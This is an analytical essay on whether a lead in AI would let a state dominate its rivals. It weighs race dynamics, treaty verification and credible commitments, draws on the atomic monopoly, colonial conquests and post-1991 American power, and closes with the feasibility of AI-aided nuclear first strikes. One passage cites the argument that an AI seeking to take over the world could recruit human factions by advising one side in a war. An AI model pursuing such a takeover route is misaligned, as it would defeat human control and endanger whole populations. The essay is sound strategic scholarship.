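With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Inspectors would not have to be very reliable to give it that much confidence. But if racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the chance would have to be above one half. If racing alone were worth more than 10, the state should race even if it were sure that its rival would not.

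Racing alone is worth only 2 in their table because they expect it to lead to war, loss of control or tyranny at home. A government that was more optimistic about these dangers would not be in a trust dilemma. Even a government that sees the dangers might race, as in their own example. If the United States thinks building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and holding back carries a 20% risk that China builds it instead, the United States will build superintelligence. An agreement would help only if it lowered that 20% risk.

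Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning an AI race would let a state dominate its rivals. AI might improve in many small steps, so the leader would have to be many steps ahead before it could dominate anyone. Rivals could prevent that by stealing its models or sabotaging its data centres. Even an intelligence explosion might not give the state that started it an advantage, because that state could lose control of its AI. They therefore lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as if neither state raced.

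They infer that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But in the table, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival should still race. They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, and they also argue that cooperation brings benefits of its own and that a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. If the benefits of cooperation raised the value of mutual restraint to 4, a state should hold back whenever it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same.

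Doubts about whether a lead would be decisive also weaken the case for attacking the leading country. A rival that expected to catch up would have little reason to risk a nuclear war. But it would have to be confident of catching up, and that could be hard if the leading country's politicians were telling voters that victory was close.

Katzke and Futerman admit that a treaty covering all AI would probably fail, since the same systems have military and civilian uses. They are hopeful about verifying a treaty on superintelligence because they expect a superintelligence project to look different from civilian AI. It may not look different, though. Anthropic's AI already does most of the company's programming, so ordinary work there could be hard to tell apart from the research a treaty would ban.

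### How a leader could make its promises believable

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could reassure its rivals while keeping its lead. They think this is easier than it looks, because rivals would be uncertain about several things. In the earlier example, the rival should go to war if its chance of being dominated is above 40%. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the United States would get it, and a 90% chance that the United States would then use it to end the rival's independence. Multiplied together, these give a 44% chance of being dominated, so the rival would attack. If reassurance lowered the last figure to 75%, the overall chance would fall to 37%, and the rival would not attack. Sabotage would still be worthwhile, because it requires only a 4% chance.

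A public promise would achieve little by itself. In Patell and Guest's formal model, it restrains an aggressive leader only if the leader would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries could do little to a state that had become dominant. Spending money to prove good intentions would not work either. A leader that secretly planned conquest would gain even more than a peaceful one by avoiding an early war, so it would be at least as willing to spend it.

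They also suggest several reforms that need no new technology. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint, require AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, and give Congress more say over first strikes and covert action. But a law like the war powers bill of 2014 might not cover an AI-enabled attack, because the bill applied only to combat expected to last more than a week. Tighter oversight of secret weapons programmes could also backfire by suggesting that new AI weapons were on the way. Patell and Guest think that none of these measures would be enough alone, but that several together might be.

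Stronger measures would give the leader a material reason to keep its word. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. The host could then destroy the chips if the leader attacked anyone. Patell and Guest consider this kind of arrangement one of the more promising signals. However, a dominant state might be able to seize the chips, or be so rich that it no longer needed them.

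The leader could also build weapons that it could not use to attack first. For example, a missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace is simpler to build than one that has to identify who started a war. But the rival would need proof that nobody could remove the restriction and that the leader was not hiding other weapons. An automatic penalty, such as cutting power to the leader's military data centres if the leader struck first, would need similar proof. The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 included a milder automatic penalty: United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them.

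The most convincing guarantee would be AI that was unable to help destroy another country's independence, or that always refused to. Nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse so reliably, and rivals would have to be sure the leader had no secret, unrestricted system. Ordinary scientific research by a restricted system might also lead to new weapons. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

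### What governments have done so far

Defenders of MAIM take their main example from nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja compare sabotage of AI with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which included air strikes in 2025. The strikes are evidence that a powerful state will use force to keep a weaker one from getting a dangerous technology, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the strikes are a poor guide to whether China would bomb American data centres or the United States would bomb Chinese ones. Hendrycks and Khoja do not name any state that has attacked a rival's AI project to keep the rival from taking the lead.

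States may already have some of the means to carry out such an attack. Patell and Guest suggest that hackers such as Volt Typhoon, a group that American agencies link to the Chinese government, might be able to cut off power to important military data centres. Having this ability does not amount to threatening to use it, and China would have other uses for such access in a war.

In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models. According to Anthropic, leading models in China have since become less open.

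Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The US government announced it on 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, along with a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune. The two governments are due to hold their next exchange by November.

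Such a channel could help with the false alarms that worry Arnold, because a government could ask about a suspicious project before acting against it. Patell and Guest think that regular diplomacy also gives rivals fresh evidence of each other's intentions and a place to negotiate stronger commitments. But either government could give private assurances that it didn't intend to keep. To rely on them, Beijing and Washington would each need some way to check what laboratories in the other country were doing.

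## What earlier technological leads let states do

The closest real test of these arguments began in August 1945, when the United States became the only country with atomic bombs. For four years, its rival, the Soviet Union, feared those bombs and had none of its own. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) describes a Europe in ruins, a Britain close to financial crisis and a Soviet Union busy rebuilding, which left the United States as the undisputed world power. Yet the United States did not rule the Soviet Union, stop it from building a bomb, or keep it from taking control of most of eastern Europe.

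### A monopoly with few bombs

The American government kept the size of its early nuclear stockpile secret until 1993, when Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released the figures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. The Department of Energy's official list (1993) starts with two bombs. Gartner's table of historical statistics, *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives higher numbers for every year.

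| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

The two counts differ by more than a factor of two in 1947 and 1948, but by either count the United States had few bombs for most of its monopoly and added the most in the final year. In April 1947 the stockpile consisted of parts for perhaps seven bombs, none of them assembled. Air force planners had asked in September 1945 for at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466, to fight another great power. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought this excessive because he expected each bomb to destroy a larger area than the planners had assumed. By the official count, the United States did not have 123 bombs until 1949.

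Delivering the bombs was also difficult. At first only specially modified B-29s could carry them, and a B-29 could not fly from the United States to the main Soviet cities and back. The first plan for a war against the Soviet Union, Pincher, therefore depended on bases in Britain, Egypt and India, according to *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000). In 1947 a writer in an air force journal proposed sending crews on one-way missions.

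### What planners expected an atomic attack to achieve

American planners did not think the bomb would win a war by itself. Gentile finds that they saw it as a more powerful version of the bombing they had used against Germany and Japan. They planned to use it against oil, transport, ball bearings and similar industries, and the Pincher plan still included an invasion of the Soviet Union in case bombing was not enough. In 1948, while drafting a later plan called Crankshaft, planners considered trying to break the Soviet will to fight by killing civilians on a large scale, but decided against it because they did not know enough about how attacks on people affect a country's will.

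That October the Secretary of Defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff what an atomic offensive would do to the Soviet war effort. A committee of six officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon answered in May 1949. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) examined a plan called Trojan, under which bombers would attack 70 Soviet urban areas with 133 bombs in about 30 days. That was more bombs than the United States had at the start of 1949. The committee's instructions did not cover whether the bombers would get through, and it assumed that every bomb would reach its target area and that half would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point.

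Even on those assumptions, they expected the offensive to reduce Soviet industrial capacity by only 30 to 40%, and not permanently. It might kill 2.7 million of the 28 million people in the target cities and injure another 4 million. The Soviet government would not surrender or lose control of the country. Most Soviet people would see the bombing as proof that their government's propaganda was true, and would be more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance quickly into western Europe and the Middle East, though it would weaken later as fuel ran short.

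The committee still judged the bomb to be the only means of doing serious damage quickly, and expected its early use to greatly reduce Allied casualties in the rest of the war. The Joint Chiefs broadly accepted the committee's findings, but they expected the Soviet oil industry to suffer more than the average and regarded the claims about morale as informed opinion. The Soviet Union's recent war with Germany gives some support to the committee's doubts about a surrender. The country had lost about 27 million people, ten times the deaths that the committee predicted, and had fought on after losing much of its industry and territory.

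The next war plan, Offtackle, took the committee's view as given. According to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, it assumed that the Western allies would lose most of continental Europe, hold Britain and North Africa, and fight their way back as they had in 1944. The limited evidence suggests that Soviet planners expected much the same war. Neither side thought that a nuclear monopoly or near-monopoly would let the United States win in a month.

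### What Washington got from Moscow

Truman hoped that the bomb would help him in his dealings with Stalin, but he never made an explicit nuclear threat against the Soviet Union. Stalin expected pressure anyway and decided that the safest response was to look unafraid, a policy he called "tenacity and steadfastness". When the foreign ministers met in London in September 1945, the Americans hoped the Soviet delegation would be more willing to compromise, but it was more stubborn. Holloway thinks the bomb made Stalin more cautious about war but less willing to make concessions that might look like weakness. United Nations talks on placing atomic energy under international control also failed in 1946.

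The Berlin blockade is the best evidence that the American atomic monopoly deterred anything. In June 1948 Soviet forces closed the land routes to West Berlin, and in July Truman sent B-29s to Europe to signal that the United States might defend the city with atomic weapons. The aircraft lacked the modifications needed to carry atomic bombs. American and British transport aircraft supplied the city, Soviet forces did not shoot them down, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. Fear of the bomb may have restrained him. But he had reasons to avoid another large war even against an enemy without atomic weapons, and he had started the blockade while the monopoly was intact.

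While it had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, the United States found it easier to get concessions from Britain than from the Soviet Union. In the months before the Berlin blockade, American nuclear diplomacy focused more directly on Britain, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. Wartime agreements gave Britain half of the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo and a right to be consulted before the United States used an atomic weapon. Britain gave up both in January 1948, when it badly needed American money. The bomb also made American leaders more confident about promising to defend western Europe, which they did in the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949. The monopoly probably helped the United States protect and lead its allies, but there is little sign that it helped change Soviet actions in territory the Soviet army already held.

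### Espionage and the end of the monopoly

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. Spies had already given his scientists a great deal of information. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had described the American plutonium bomb in detail, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it.

Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years in building an atomic bomb. Its scientists learned from a stolen design what would work, but they still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium in a country that the war had devastated. They tested their bomb on 29 August 1949, twenty months after the government's original target date. The CIA had expected the bomb to take several years longer.

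Without Soviet espionage, the American nuclear monopoly might have lasted until 1950 or 1951. Those extra years could have mattered more than the first four, because the American stockpile reached 299 bombs in 1950 and 438 in 1951, by the official count. Soon after the Soviet test, American analysts tentatively estimated that about 200 bombs, if they reached their targets, might knock the United States out of a war. The Soviet Union was larger and its industry more scattered, so defeating it might have taken more. Espionage may therefore have ended the monopoly shortly before the United States could have done decisive damage.

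The United States soon took the lead again with the hydrogen bomb, which it first tested in November 1952. Slantchev says this lead disappeared in less than a year, when the Soviet Union exploded its own fusion bomb. Holloway describes that bomb, tested in August 1953, as an intermediate type, and says Soviet scientists did not show they could build a true superbomb until November 1955. Either way, the weapon frightened American leaders more than it emboldened them. At a dinner in Geneva in 1955, Eisenhower warned Soviet leaders that a country using such weapons risked destroying itself.

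### A large lead in Korea

The United States had lost its nuclear monopoly by the time North Korea attacked in June 1950, starting the Korean War, but its lead was still very large. It had hundreds of bombs, while the Soviet Union had produced enough plutonium for its third bomb only at the end of December. Stalin approved the attack anyway, though Holloway thinks the communist victory in China influenced him more than the Soviet bomb did.

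Chinese leaders then had to decide whether to fight American troops. Opponents feared that the United States would use the bomb to avoid defeat. Supporters argued that China's alliance with the Soviet Union would deter the Americans, and they won the argument. The tiny Soviet arsenal therefore gave China some confidence, even though it could have done far less damage to the United States than American bombers could have done in return.

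American officials repeatedly considered using the bomb in the Korean War but found reasons not to. Korea had few good targets, and a bomb dropped near the front might kill the troops it was meant to help. Attacking bases in China would widen the war, and America's NATO allies were strongly opposed. Eisenhower later claimed that nuclear threats had brought about the armistice of July 1953. Evidence from Russian archives suggests that Stalin's death that March led to it instead. The American lead may have helped keep Soviet troops out of the war, but it did not keep China out or let the United States unify Korea.

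### The debate over preventive war

Some Americans wanted to use the atomic monopoly before it ended. In Britain, Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill, among others, made similar arguments. After the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini, an official US board recommended redefining aggression so that the country could attack an enemy preparing a nuclear strike. The Joint Chiefs did not argue against the recommendation. They put those paragraphs in brackets when they sent the report to Truman, and told him that the decision was political.

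Gentile describes two officials who publicly advocated preventive war in 1950. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post. Truman wrote in his memoirs, after deterrence had become official doctrine, that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace". Gentile thinks Truman made the policy of the 1940s sound more settled than it had been.

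The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in *The Cold War and After* (2012) that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger in the Cold War than many scholars realised. He had doubted this himself until he studied the documents. The reviewers in Jervis, Betts and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (2012) admire the book but have reservations. Richard Betts objects that Trachtenberg makes too little of the difference between preventive war and pre-emptive war, which is an attack on an enemy that is about to strike. He also thinks Trachtenberg sets out the case for preventive war more fully than the case against it. Robert Jervis doubts that leaders are as consistent as Trachtenberg's method makes them look, because they often improvise.

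Betts's distinction matters for the 1940s because some officers wanted to attack only if a Soviet strike was coming, while Anderson was willing to attack even if none was. Still, Trachtenberg's evidence strongly suggests that Americans seriously considered using their lead. Matthews and Anderson spoke a year after the Soviet test, when the United States had lost its monopoly but had more bombs than ever. A government may be most tempted to use a lead when it can see the lead ending.

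### Why the monopoly did not lead to domination

In a comment on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about Bostrom's book, Joshua Fox suggests that the United States could have dominated the world if it had attacked Soviet cities at once and kept replacing its bombs. Another commenter replies that losing a few cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had survived the German invasion, and would have given Stalin a reason to overrun the rest of Europe. The stockpile figures and the Harmon report support the reply. In 1946 the United States had about ten bombs and could not have replaced them quickly.

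The Soviet army was the second obstacle, and would have remained one even if American factories had produced bombs faster. Stalin could not hit American cities, but he could deter an attack by threatening to occupy allied cities such as Paris with ordinary troops. A much larger atomic offensive might have destroyed the fuel and railways that his army needed. But the United States would then have had to govern a ruined country of nearly 200 million people with an army it had just mostly demobilised.

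Moral and political limits are harder to weigh. Truman did not want to use the bomb again after Nagasaki, American opinion was against striking first, and allied governments would probably have refused to provide bases for an unprovoked attack. Eisenhower complained in 1953 about a "tabu" on atomic weapons and wanted to destroy it, so some leaders did feel constrained. But the Joint Chiefs could not promise Truman a quick victory with few American losses, and nobody knows whether these limits would have held if they could have.

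American leaders also expected the Soviet Union to take longer to build a bomb than it did. If the CIA had predicted a Soviet test in 1949, Truman would have had a stronger motive to act, but still only the few dozen bombs of 1948. The misjudgment therefore probably explains the lack of urgency better than it explains why the United States didn't attempt conquest.

The American nuclear monopoly is good evidence that inventing a revolutionary weapon first is not enough. The inventor also has to manufacture the weapon, deliver it and deal with the rival's other forces. The monopoly is weaker evidence about a leader who is ahead in everything. An actor with automated factories, better aircraft and a robot army might overcome the two most solid obstacles, the shortage of bombs and the Soviet tanks.

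### Whether nuclear threats win concessions

One monopoly is a small sample, so political scientists have also studied later crises. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined just over 200 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state threatened force unless another changed its behaviour. Nuclear-armed states got what they demanded about 20% of the time, compared with about 32% for states without nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann conclude that nuclear weapons deter attacks but do not help their owners force other states to change their behaviour. In their view, nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing territory, and a threat to use one over a limited dispute is not believable because doing so would harm the attacker's own interests too much.

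Matthew Kroenig reached nearly the opposite result. He studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with more warheads achieved its basic aims in 54% of cases, and the side with fewer in 15%. He argues that a state with more weapons would suffer less in a nuclear war and is therefore willing to run a greater risk of one.

Sechser and Fuhrmann disagree with Kroenig mostly because the two sides ask different questions. Sechser and Fuhrmann compare nuclear states with non-nuclear states, and count a success only if the target gives in to a demand. Kroenig compares larger arsenals with smaller ones, and can count a state as successful if it keeps what it already has, so some of his successes look more like deterrence than compellence.

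Both data sets have weaknesses. Nuclear powers may make harder demands than other states, and weak countries may give way to them before being threatened, so the raw gap between 20% and 32% does not show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. Kroenig's 52 observations count each of 26 pairs of opponents twice, once from each side. If three of the superior side's 14 successes were really draws, its success rate would fall from 54% to 42%. The United States was also the superior side in many of the crises, and it had other advantages, such as its navy and wealth.

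Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, object to counting crises at all. They examine four that supporters of superiority cite: the Cuban missile crisis, the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969, the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 and the Kargil crisis between India and Pakistan. From declassified records, they conclude that the leaders involved saw superiority as irrelevant at best and a source of dangerous pressure at worst. They also think the outcomes depended too much on personalities, mistakes and luck for anyone to treat the crises as interchangeable data.

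The Cuban missile crisis can be used to argue either that nuclear superiority gives a state leverage or that it doesn't. The United States had 25,540 nuclear weapons in 1962, according to the Department of Energy, several times as many as the Soviet Union. Khrushchev removed his missiles from Cuba, which counts as an American win. But Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, concessions that superiority was supposed to make unnecessary. Leaders' own words cannot settle the question, because the larger arsenal might have made Kennedy bolder without his ever saying so. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues more broadly that both theories and histories have failed to explain many American nuclear choices, partly because the methods for studying them are so weak.

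The crises Kroenig studied are weak evidence about a decisive lead, because in most of them the weaker side could still retaliate. The more relevant cases are those in which a nuclear power threatened a country that had neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally. The nuclear power could have destroyed its target and stayed safe, yet such threats often failed. Neither set of cases includes a leading state whose most powerful weapons were precise enough to use in a limited dispute.

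### Conquest in Mexico and Peru

Technological leads have sometimes let states conquer others. Fox's main example of a decisive strategic advantage is the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, each of which had millions of subjects and was defeated by a few hundred men. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. The Spaniards had steel swords and armour, horses, guns and ocean-going ships, and their enemies had none of these.

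Other commenters on KatjaGrace's post point out that most of the army that besieged the Aztec capital was indigenous. Tens of thousands of soldiers came from Tlaxcala and other cities that hated Aztec rule, and many expected to be better off afterwards. More Spaniards had joined Cortés since his landing. In Peru, Pizarro arrived just as Atahualpa was winning a civil war, and peoples the Incas had conquered sided with the Spanish.

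Disease helped the Spaniards conquer the Aztecs and Incas as much as any weapon did. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the emperor and a large part of the population. An epidemic had probably also killed the Inca emperor before the Spaniards invaded, which started a civil war. Later epidemics kept reducing the native population for a century, leaving fewer people who could rebel. The Spaniards had not planned the epidemics and were largely immune. A technological leader that used disease as a weapon today would have to fear that it would spread to its own population.

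Daniel Kokotajlo argues in the same discussion that local allies make the example stronger, because an AI system trying to take over the world would also find human factions to help it. It might do this by advising one side in a war, perhaps ending up in charge once the war was over. This is a fair reply to the view that a leader has to defeat everybody else at once. The Tlaxcalans helped the Spaniards because they did not know what Spanish rule would be like. Governments that know about Cortés might be harder to recruit, though many would still be tempted by help against a neighboring enemy.

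The conquests also continued long after the famous battles. An independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572, and the last Maya kingdom until 1697. Neither the Aztecs nor the Incas could strike back at Spain, so a failed expedition would have done the Spanish crown very little harm. A state with a technological lead cannot safely keep trying against rivals that could retaliate with missiles or engineered diseases.

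### European empires in the nineteenth century

Industrial technology gave European states an even larger advantage. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns and artillery killed about 10,000 people and lost fewer than 50. By a common estimate, European states controlled or had once controlled more than four-fifths of the world's land by 1914. These empires are better evidence than the imagined battles behind Kokotajlo's thirty-year rule, because the Europeans had to govern the places they conquered as well as win battles.

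European empires governed with local help. In 1857 the British in India had roughly five Indian soldiers for every European one. When many of those Indian soldiers rebelled that year, Britain came close to losing the north of the country, and it won partly because other Indian troops stayed loyal. Princes and local officials also did much of the tax collection. In tropical Africa, malaria killed so many Europeans that they seldom went far inland until quinine came into regular use in the mid-nineteenth century.

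A large technological lead did not always result in conquest. Britain used steamships to defeat China in the war of 1839 to 1842 and forced the Chinese government to give up Hong Kong and open five ports, but it did not try to rule China. China had no way to hurt Britain in return. Where weapons spread, the advantage could vanish. Ethiopia bought modern rifles, some of them from Italy, and used them to defeat an Italian army at Adwa in 1896.

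These empires come closer than the atomic monopoly to showing what a broad lead can achieve. A state ahead in transport, medicine, weapons and finance could conquer distant peoples cheaply and govern them for generations. No state took the whole world, and most colonies became independent once their people had organised and acquired modern weapons, or once ruling them cost more than it brought in. A leading state with cheap surveillance and machines that reliably obeyed it would depend less on local soldiers and tax collectors, the weak point of every European empire.

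### American superiority after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union left the United States with no military equal, and its victory over Iraq in 1991 persuaded many people that it could win almost any battle quickly. Bacevich writes in *Tailors to the Emperor* that some influential strategists had convinced themselves well before the September 11 attacks that preventive war was both desirable and feasible. George W. Bush announced it as doctrine in June 2002. *Nuclear Deterrence, Preventive War, and Counterproliferation* (Record 2004) describes the "war on terrorism" as really a war to stop hostile states from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. Bush adopted the policy that Truman had rejected and applied it to far weaker countries.

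The Americans won quickly in Iraq in 2003, but they found no stockpiles of the weapons of mass destruction they had come for, and they spent eight years fighting insurgents and trying to hold the country together. Later Iraqi governments often kept close ties with Iran, America's main enemy in the region. In Afghanistan, the Taliban retook power in August 2021, before the last American troops had left. Precise weapons were little use against fighters the Americans could not tell apart from civilians.

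A leader with far better surveillance might find such fighters. But the United States also wanted Iraqis and Afghans to accept the governments it had helped to set up, and surveillance would not have made those governments popular or honest. A leader willing to rule by fear alone would have an easier task than the United States had.

North Korea avoided invasion. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the country's plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon. American aircraft could have destroyed it, but North Korean artillery could have shelled Seoul, so the administration negotiated a freeze instead. The agreement broke down, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. For the twelve years in between, its artillery had protected it much as the Soviet army had protected Stalin before 1949, by threatening a nearby friend of the United States.

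American pressure has sometimes disarmed a country. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, after years of sanctions and secret talks and a few months after the fall of Baghdad. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korean officials have since cited his fate as a reason to keep their weapons. An American attack on North Korea would have been far less dangerous before 2006 than it would be today, when a war might also mean nuclear strikes on Seoul, Tokyo or American cities. To disarm North Korea by force now, the United States would need a counterforce strike that destroyed the country's nuclear weapons before they could be launched.

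## Whether a leader could disarm nuclear rivals

North Korea has about 60 nuclear warheads, China about 620 and Russia about 4,400. Disarming China or Russia would be a much larger task than disarming North Korea, and a leader that tried and failed could lose dozens of cities.

In a March 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe three ways to undermine a rival's second-strike capability. The attacker could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons before launch, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the command system that carries launch orders. Or it could build missile defences capable of stopping the rival's retaliation. Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect AI to help with each, but they doubt it will let any state disarm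 a major nuclear power unless progress is so fast that rivals have no time to respond.

### What an attacker would have to destroy

These estimates come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Status of World Nuclear Forces, 2026* (2026). Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bomber bases, and the stockpile also includes warheads in storage.

| Country | Deployed strategic warheads | Military stockpile |
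|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 |
| United States | 1,670 | 3,700 |
| China | 34 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 |

India has about 190 warheads, Pakistan 170 and Israel 90. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

Russia spreads its deployed warheads over about 324 intercontinental missiles, 13 missile submarines and a fleet of bombers, according to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). Some of the missiles are in silos and others are on trucks. China has six missile submarines and more intercontinental missile launchers than either Russia or the United States, but it seems to store most of its warheads away from the missiles.

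### The arithmetic of a first strike

Suppose a rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. On average, five launchers survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. At 99% per launcher, the chance that none survives is about 37%. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.9% chance of destroying each one.

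Russia's 324 land-based missiles are a larger target. If an attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each one, about 16 would survive, carrying some 45 warheads. Even with a 99.9% chance for each, the attacker would have more than a one-in-four chance of missing at least one, and it would still have to deal with the submarines.

If the launchers share a weakness, their chances of survival are no longer independent, which can greatly change the result. Suppose the attacker has a 60% chance of disabling the command system so that no launcher gets an order to fire. If that fails, the attacker still has a 95% chance of disabling each launcher. The chance that the rival cannot retaliate at all rises from 0.6% to about 60%, although the average number of launchers able to fire falls only from five to two.

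The attacker can have a shared weakness too. If it relies on one algorithm to find all 100 launchers, the algorithm might have a 95% chance of finding every launcher and a 5% chance of picking out 100 decoys instead. The average number of surviving launchers is again five, but the attacker now faces a 5% chance of retaliation by the whole arsenal.

A state seeking to rule the world would also face several nuclear rivals. A 90% chance of disarming each of the other eight nuclear-armed states would give only a 43% chance of disarming them all. Some of them might be allies that it did not need to disarm, but alliances can also add targets. Pimpale notes that NATO's treaty would commit Britain and France to respond if China attacked the United States, though it is unclear whether they would.

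### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic radiation, so navies rely mainly on sound, which the ocean distorts and background noise often masks. Winter-Levy says that nuclear-powered submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide underwater. A Russian missile submarine can carry 64 to 96 warheads, so an attacker that missed one might lose all its large cities.

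AI might find a submarine by matching signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that respond to steel hulls, and satellite images of wakes, even when each signal is too weak to be useful separately. Underwater drones could then follow the submarine.

Experts disagree about whether satellites could detect submarines. Pimpale proposes a large constellation of radar satellites to detect the surface wakes of moving submarines, and others that fire laser pulses to detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, are much more sceptical about wakes. They say a shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar satellite might detect only if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots, 100 metres down, would make no detectable waves. Crews of missile submarines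 on patrol try to stay slow and deep, so even a very capable AI would have no detectable wake to analyse.

Pimpale accepts that only underwater drones could track submarines consistently. Winter-Levy objects that covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, that most have little endurance, and that rivals could sabotage any near their own coasts. Rivals could also play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites research by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Fetter and Sankaran take their wave measurements from a 1987 book by Stefanick, so their scepticism is not entirely independent of his.

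Submarines have been vulnerable before. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy could often track Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy says this never gave the United States the ability to carry out a splendid first strike, but the episode shows that a navy can fall behind for years before it adapts.

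### Mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that can hide under netting, bridges or in tunnels, and move at night or under cloud cover. Winter-Levy thinks AI is better suited to finding these trucks than to finding submarines. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so anyone can use pictures of them to train an image-recognition system.

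The attacker could bombard the area around each mobile launcher with nuclear warheads without knowing the launcher's exact position. On open ground, a launcher travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of its last known position after half an hour, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. After ten minutes, the area would be only a ninth as large, so faster intelligence could greatly reduce the number of warheads the attacker needed. Doubling the launcher's speed would quadruple the area.

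Ordinary satellite cameras work only in daylight and clear weather, which coincide about 30% of the time over land. Fetter and Sankaran checked hourly weather data for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that a satellite could have observed all four at once less than 1% of the year. Constant tracking would need radar. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office put the cost of large military radar satellites at about $1 billion each. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million.

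The saving is smaller than it looks because each small satellite can survey only about a hundredth of the area that a large one can. Matching one large satellite would take about a hundred small ones and cost $500 million to $1 billion. However, launch costs have fallen steeply since the 1990s, and many small satellites can pass over the same place more often than one large one. Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of them could keep the Earth's surface under constant watch.

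The attacker would still have to recognise what it saw. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that looked like an ordinary lorry, of which there were hundreds of thousands on Soviet roads. Rivals can also keep their best disguises for wartime, so an algorithm that had found every launcher in peacetime might fail when the attacker first relied on it.

### Command systems

An attacker could prevent retaliation without destroying every missile if it stopped its rival from ordering a launch. AI might help by tracking mobile command posts or breaking into the networks that carry orders. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken retaliation, and the hardest to assess. Even delaying a launch order might help, because the attacker could use the time to find more launchers.

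Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that nuclear weapons are old and simple. They are not on a network, so nobody can hack them directly, though the systems that transmit orders might be vulnerable. Those systems have many backups, including a Russian missile regiment whose missiles carry launch-code transmitters instead of warheads. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, where they could survive a direct nuclear hit, and better AI would not change how much rock protects them.

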